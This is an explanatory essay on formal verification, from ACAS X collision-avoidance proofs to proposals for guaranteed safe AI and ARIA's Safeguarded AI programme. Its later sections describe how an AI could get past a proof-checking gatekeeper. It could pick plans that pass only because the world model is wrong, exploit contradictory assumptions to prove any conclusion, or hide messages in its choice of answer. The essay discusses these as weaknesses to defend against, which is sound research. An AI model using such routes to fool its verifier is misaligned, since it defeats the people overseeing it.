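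Passing the comparison does not cover the whole system either. ACAS X interpolates between the states in its table, so an advisory can score highest between two states without scoring highest at either. Suppose "climb" scores 10 in one state and 0 in the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 in both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, and "level off" scores highest with 6. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and ignored adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

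A proof also depends on the model's assumptions about people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory. A theorem that assumes pilots comply with advisories would not have covered that flight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relaxed the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre against the other aircraft. They proved that the pilot still has a winning strategy from suitable starting states, provided the pilot's aircraft can out-accelerate the intruder by a fixed margin.

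### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. To save storage, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate its table of turn advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, one of the first practical network verifiers. They proved, for instance, that certain networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network's output violated a rule about when the advice may change.

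According to Ladner and colleagues, the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The networks have 300 neurons each and are now used in a standard benchmark of 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem in the 2026 competition. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that these networks violate a property, which is useful when the property holds for most inputs but not all. But that probability depends on the assumed distribution of inputs.

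All these results concern single outputs, so a network can satisfy every listed property and still give a sequence of advisories that ends in a collision. One way to account for the motion is to calculate, step by step, every position the aircraft could reach, but the approximation errors build up and the guarantee covers only a fixed period.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoided this by reusing existing hybrid-system proofs. If a network controlled the cart, the braking proof would already cover the motion. A verifier would only have to show that the network brakes whenever

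v²/(2b) ≤ d < vT + v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second, this applies when the wall is at least 40 but less than 60 metres away. If the network passes, the cart is safe indefinitely. The condition contains v², which ordinary network verifiers can't handle, so the team approximated such terms with straight lines and checked any apparent violation exactly.

They applied the method to networks that issue vertical advisories, using the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. With an intruder in level flight, the networks' advice was provably safe if the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but unsafe after each of the six stronger advisories. In one case, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice and caused a near-collision 6 seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, the two safe cases failed as well. The analysis also left out "clear of conflict",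 so the positive results cover only part of the networks' behavior.

These proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) adds errors in sensing, computation and actuation to the safety proof. The proof is again a game, in which one player chooses the control actions and the other chooses the errors. For the cart, suppose the measured distance may be wrong by up to 1 metre and the measured speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. A safe controller has to assume the worst case, so at a measured 20 metres per second it needs a measured distance of about 63.5 metres to continue, instead of the 60 metres needed with exact measurements.

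Language models have begun to do some of the human work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses them to propose control strategies and state the assumptions behind each one. If a proof assistant checks the result, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem.

### Bounding the difference between two models

A safety theorem about the modeled cart applies to the real cart only if the wheels, brakes and sensors behave as the model assumes. Engineers have three main ways to strengthen the connection between the model and the real cart.

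Approximate bisimulation, which Girard and Pappas developed, compares a simple model with a more detailed one by relating their states. Related states must have outputs within a distance δ of each other. Whenever either model takes a step from a pair of related states, the other must be able to take one that leaves the new states related. If the models start in related states, each can then keep its outputs within δ of the other's indefinitely.

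Suppose a speed controller halves the cart's deviation from its target speed every second. The simple model is y → 0.5y, where y is the deviation. A more detailed model is x → 0.5x + w, where w is the effect of bumps in the track and is at most 0.1 metres per second in size. If x and y differ by at most 0.2, then after one step they differ by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The relation "differ by at most 0.2" is therefore an invariant of the two models run side by side. Conversely, the detailed model can always match the simple one by taking w = 0.

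As with the water tank in the first section, a proof about the simple model's speed carries over if it leaves a margin of 0.2 metres per second. That margin does not cover position, because a speed error of that size adds up to 12 metres in a minute. Systems that amplify small differences may have no useful δ. The method also compares one mathematical model with another, so it does not justify the bottom-level assumption.

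### Widening the model to fit recorded behaviour

In conformance testing, engineers first record how the machine behaves, then check whether the model allows each recorded run. If it does not, they widen the model until it does, for example by allowing weaker brakes or larger disturbances. They then have to repeat the safety proof, because the wider model permits more behaviour.

Suppose the weakest of the cart's recorded stops had a deceleration of 4.8 instead of the assumed 5. With b = 4.8, the cart needs 61.7 metres to postpone braking, so the old threshold of 60 metres was unsafe. With the new threshold, the theorem covers every recorded stop, but not a stop on ice if nobody tested one.

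Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS X similarly used two major flight tests, with 279 scripted encounters, to help update and validate their simulation tools. Even if 279 randomly chosen encounters had all matched a model, a mismatch in about 1 per cent of encounters would remain statistically plausible. Widening a model also has a drawback, because allowing for very weak brakes or very slow pilots may leave no action that is provably safe.

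### Checking the model during operation

A runtime monitor checks the assumptions while the machine is running. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from the verified model. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula that relates the state before a step to the state after it, and a program evaluates the formula on measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that ModelPlex comes with a proof that its monitors preserve safety. It also extends the method to uncertain measurements.

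For the cart's controller, the formula is "brake, or d ≥ vT + v²/(2b)". If an unverified neural network outputs a command to keep going at 45 metres, the monitor rejects the command before the cart acts on it and brakes instead. The cart still satisfies the invariant at that moment, so the proof guarantees that braking will stop it in time.

A monitor of the motion offers no such guarantee, because it fires only after the model has been wrong. Suppose the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, and the cart starts braking at 45 metres. After a second, the model predicts a speed of 15 metres per second, but the sensors show 16. The monitor fires correctly, but the cart has 27 metres left and needs 32, so it hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. If it had started braking at 55 metres, the same alarm would have come with 37 metres left, and the cart would have stopped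 in time. Designers therefore have to reserve enough distance for the worst fault they want the cart to survive.

Jeannin and colleagues suggested using their safe regions to monitor ACAS X and replace any advisory that failed the test with one that passed. This would correct the disagreements in which a safe alternative existed. But in about 2 per cent of the table's states, no advisory passes even the more lenient test, so the monitor would have no provably safe replacement. Some of these states are false alarms, and in others the aircraft are already too close for any manoeuvre to separate them.

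## Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety

The ACAS X proofs combine a model of how aircraft move, a definition of a near-collision and a proof that safe advisories prevent one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same pattern for far more general AI systems. It argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in such systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

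### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a data centre. The world model predicts each server's temperature from the weather, the workload and the fan speeds, and the specification says that no server may exceed 80 °C. The AI proposes a fan schedule and a proof that it keeps every server in the model within the limit. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and passes the schedule to the fans only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand how the AI works, because the gatekeeper checks only what the AI proposes.

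Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that scientists wrote |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
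| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

At level 4, the world model must allow the abstracted version of anything the physical dynamics can do. This is the one-way commuting condition from abstract interpretation, with probabilities added. Designers can mix levels, for example by using strict models of sensors and looser models of people.

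The specification is hard to write for a concept as vague as harm. Under one definition the proposal discusses, an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Someone then has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of such an ambiguous concept is necessarily incomplete. Narrower specifications, such as a list of pathogens that a DNA synthesiser must never make, are easier to write.

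### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, had made a stronger claim a year earlier. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of an AI more capable than humans. They want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets safety rules. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesisers would also require proofs before acting. They say breaking the rules would then be "provably physically impossible".

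Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a claim can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find that way.

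This is correct for a fully specified finite machine, because a proof could in principle check every state. The proof might be impractically long, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. If the axioms don't fully specify the machine, the absence of any proof shows only that some system satisfying the axioms violates the property, and the real machine may be a different one.

The argument also fails to show that a proof makes the physical machine safe. A proof excludes violations only in systems that satisfy its axioms, and a memory chip under a Rowhammer attack does not satisfy the usual ones, so an attacker can do things to the chip that are provably impossible in the model. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among their open problems and call for ways to "quantify and bound errors" in treating a physical system as a computation. Without such bounds, nobody can prove that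 anything is physically impossible for a real device.

### How model error enters the guarantee

Suppose the verifier has proved that harm has a probability of at most ε in the world model over T steps. The real probability may be higher, because the model is not exact. One measure of its error is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two descriptions give to any event. If the model's prediction at each step is within δ of the truth, given the same history and action, then

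P(harm in the world) ≤ ε + Tδ.

To prove this, we run the model and the world side by side from the same state. When two probability distributions are within δ of each other, we can draw an outcome from each so that the two outcomes differ with probability at most δ. The runs therefore separate at each step with probability at most δ, and within T steps with probability at most Tδ. If they never separate, harm occurs in the world only if it occurs in the model, and harm occurs in the model with probability at most ε.

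With ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound grows with the number of steps:

| Steps | Contribution of the model's error | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | no useful bound |

At 1,000 steps, the model's error contributes a million times as much to the bound as the risk inside the model. Reducing ε to zero would lower it only from 0.001000001 to 0.001. To get a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹, the modellers would have to reduce δ to 10⁻¹². Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a policy that is provably safe in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, the policy is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is 99.9 per cent here.

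The true risk may be far below the bound, because the bound allows for every separation ending in harm. But δ has to hold for every action the AI might take, not just typical ones. An AI that searches millions of plans for one that achieves its goal and passes the verifier may well pick a plan that passes only because the model is wrong about it.

Such a small δ is also difficult to measure, as are rare errors in a causal abstraction. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that δ is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million trials. At one trial per second, that is five weeks for a single combination of state and action. For 10⁻¹², it is about 95,000 years.

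### From one model to a set of models

Total variation is a strict measure of error for physical quantities. If a model predicts that a cart will move at exactly 20 metres per second and it moves at 20.001, the distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the error is harmless. A range, such as 19.9 to 20.1, is a better prediction.

The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lets the world model return a set of probability distributions instead of one. This suits Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

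Suppose an AI manages a power grid that blacks out if two particular generators fail in the same hour. The world model could make various assumptions about them:

| Each generator's chance of failing in an hour | Relation between the failures | Highest chance of a blackout in an hour | Highest chance in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.002 | Independent | 0.000004 | 0.4% |
| Between 0.001 and 0.003 | Independent | 0.000009 | 0.9% |
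| Between 0.001 and 0.003 | Unknown | 0.003 | 95% |

Allowing a range of failure rates roughly doubles the risk. Dropping the assumption that the generators fail independently multiplies the hourly risk by more than 300, because a storm might disable both whenever it disables one.

With a set of models, the guarantee becomes "if the world lies in this set at every step, the probability of harm is at most ε". Under this condition, the bound needs no separate term for the model's error. If the world can leave the set with probability δ at each of T steps, the bound again includes the term Tδ.

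The verifier can't show that the world lies in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues think the developers of highly capable systems should have to justify their safety claims, and that regulators and the public should be able to challenge the assumptions. For the generators, developers would need failure records and a study of what could disable both at once. Widening the set would make the claim easier to defend, but the verifier could then prove less. If the set contained every possible world, it would have to include ours, but the verifier couldn't rule out any harm.

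### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model does not solve the safety problem, because developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Jobst Heitzig raised the same difficulty in reply to *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro, 2024), which asked for topics to clarify. He wrote that people can prove things only about a formal model, and since every model is partly wrong, it is unclear what such proofs guarantee.

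Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit might have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, for example. This advantage is a good reason to prefer their method to others, but it does not justify calling the result guaranteed, because an explicit assumption can still be false.

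They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because such an AI needs accurate predictions only for the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it could choose.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for existing verifiers, and that proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers do not describe the actual program. The gatekeeper design avoids much of this difficulty, because the gatekeeper checks a proof about a proposed action and never analyses the network. He doubts that verified software could replace neural networks, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope, because it would perform worse at the tasks where machine learning is strongest. He does not think it would help to build only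 AI tools that answer questions, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who specialize in dependable systems, agree in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing is not enough for critical systems, but they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with several layers of simpler guards. They acknowledge that this reduces the need to trust AI but doesn't remove it. For example, a guard on a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, which usually takes more AI.

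### Does known physics give a sound world model?

Andrew Dickson, another critic, objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He added that even with such rules, predicting how a virus would affect a person would require impossibly detailed data about their body.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary experience. By Omohundro's figures, they apply at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. The decoupling theorem supports him, because it implies that undiscovered particles heavier than this limit would typically change chemistry by only about (10/10¹¹)², or one part in 10²⁰.

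This also answers a warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. A revised theory would still have to match the old one's predictions under the conditions where experiments have confirmed them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

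Omohundro is probably right about the fundamental laws, but they do not guarantee a sound world model. The coarse variables we care about may follow no rule of their own, no matter how well we know the fine dynamics, as with the months of the calendar.

Even where a coarse rule exists, proving it can be extremely hard, as it was for the fluid equations. Direct calculation is usually impossible. The ten electrons in one water molecule have 30 coordinates, so recording their quantum state at ten points along each coordinate would naively take 10³⁰ numbers. Chemists and engineers instead use approximations, which they choose partly by comparing the results with experiments. Many of these approximations are excellent, but a level 4 world model would need a proof that each one is sound.

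Dickson is also right about data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer those facts from observations and allow for the uncertainty, so the world model would rest partly on statistical evidence.

Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever nature provides. Chip makers already do this with clocks and voltage margins. This works well for locks, sensors and computers, but not for the patients, customers and ecosystems that an AI's actions may affect. Similarly, a program could send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, and proving that it never does so would require a model of that server.

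### DNA synthesis as a test case

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that each piece of DNA is harmless to humans, and said such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro later said that he had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make only those. Comparing a sequence with a list is easy to verify, so this version is much more realistic. The board would then have to answer the biological question without a proof, and also consider whether someone could join several harmless pieces into a dangerous one.

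Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defended a more ambitious version. She argued that one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair lets the virus in, with no need to simulate a whole body. This over-approximates the danger, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

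Her plan shows how a conservative model can avoid an enormous calculation, but it is sound only if viruses always enter cells by attaching directly to cell-surface proteins. Dengue virus can also enter immune cells when an antibody attaches to the virus and a receptor on the cell then attaches to the antibody. A check of viral proteins against cell-surface proteins would miss this route, though it would still flag dengue because the virus can also attach to cells directly. Biologists know about this route and could add it to the model, but they have no theorem for determining when the list of routes is complete.

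### Conservative models and monitoring

Ammann's general answer to the critics is that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, the braking proof for the cart needs only a lower limit on the strength of the brakes.

She also accepts that the approach needs a subject that scientists understand well and in which neither chaos nor individual people's choices dominate the outcome. Electrical grids and supply chains are good candidates, but she does not think the approach is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the most widely used AI systems.

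Defenders also propose verifying an AI's plan for only a short period and then checking again. This makes each proof easier but does not by itself reduce the total error. Five hundred periods of two steps contribute 500 × 2δ = 1,000δ, the same as one period of 1,000 steps.

Runtime monitors can reduce the total if they detect a mismatch before it causes harm. Suppose a monitor and a backup controller prevent harm in all but a fraction r of the cases where the world departs from the model. The bound then becomes

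ε + rTδ.

With r = 0.01, the earlier figure of 0.001 falls to 0.00001. But developers also need evidence for r, and the monitor has to leave enough time to recover.

Monitoring is especially useful for learned world models, because nobody wrote their assumptions down. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) estimate such a model's error while a robot is moving. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state. When the next image arrives, the system computes its latent state and measures the distance from the prediction.

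The system uses its past prediction errors to choose a radius that should cover most future ones. It widens the radius after an error exceeds it and gradually narrows it otherwise. It then searches for the most dangerous state within that radius of its next prediction. If this state is too risky, a safety policy takes control.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. Cars using earlier methods hit an obstacle. One of these methods measured disagreement among several learned predictions, but the disagreement stayed low even though the predictions were wrong. The error measured by Cao and Bansal's method rose when the car entered the zone, and the safety policy steered the car clear of the obstacle.

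They also proved a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which it does so is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

Here α is the target share, α_traj and α_cal are tolerances the designer chooses when calibrating the system on earlier runs, and λ sets how quickly the system adapts. If α, α_traj and λ are all 0.05 and T is 1,000, the limit is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. The error could exceed the radius on 120 of the 1,000 steps, and those might be the most dangerous ones.

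The theorem assumes that the new run is statistically like the calibration runs, which may be false on an unfamiliar surface. The system also estimates the true state with a learned program, so an obstacle that this program misses may produce no measurable error. The method makes a fallible model safer to use, but it comes nowhere near establishing a δ of one in a million.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

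The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal, started it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

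The programme has since changed direction. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a phase to develop specialised AI for the work because the programme's leaders now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, says that the £18 million set aside for that phase went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. By then she had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become an adviser. The plan also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

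ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and now prioritises cybersecurity. The first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. In late 2026 the page listed eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

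Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. According to Ammann, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Engineers also build computers to match a formal model, so the bottom-level assumption is easier to defend for software than for a power grid or a human body. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can build sound models of those harder subjects. On ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the theory teams' goal is still to find ways to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of them.

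### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of very difficult theorems, including the Navier–Stokes result. This removes one of the main practical objections to formal verification, that it required years of expert labour. People can rely on a proof from an AI they do not trust, because a proof that is hard to find can still be easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of only 300 lines.

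More detailed models become practical when proofs take little effort to produce. Engineers could add caches or sensor errors to a model and have an AI repair the proofs that break, such as the hundreds that stalled the work on seL4's time protection. When a test shows that the brakes are weaker than engineers assumed, they could widen the model to include the weaker brakes and prove safety again the same day. AI might also prove that one formal model is a sound abstraction of another, which would be progress toward parts of a level 4 world model.

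Better proofs, however, reduce only ε in the error bound. They leave Tδ unchanged unless someone also improves the model and measures how well it matches the world. Ammann says that as proof search grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. She wants tools that help by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

A powerful prover can also exploit mistakes in those assumptions. Suppose a long world model includes one assumption that a valve always closes within one second and another that it always takes at least two. These assumptions are contradictory, so any conclusion follows from them, including "no plan can cause harm". A human might never notice the contradiction, but an AI searching for any valid proof could find and use it, and the checker would accept the proof because every step would be correct.

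An untrusted AI could also hide a message in its choice among several valid answers. To prevent this, Ammann would require a second proof, showing that no other answer meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can send at most one bit. Many fan schedules keep the servers cool, so the fan schedule would not qualify unless the specification also included a rule for selecting one.
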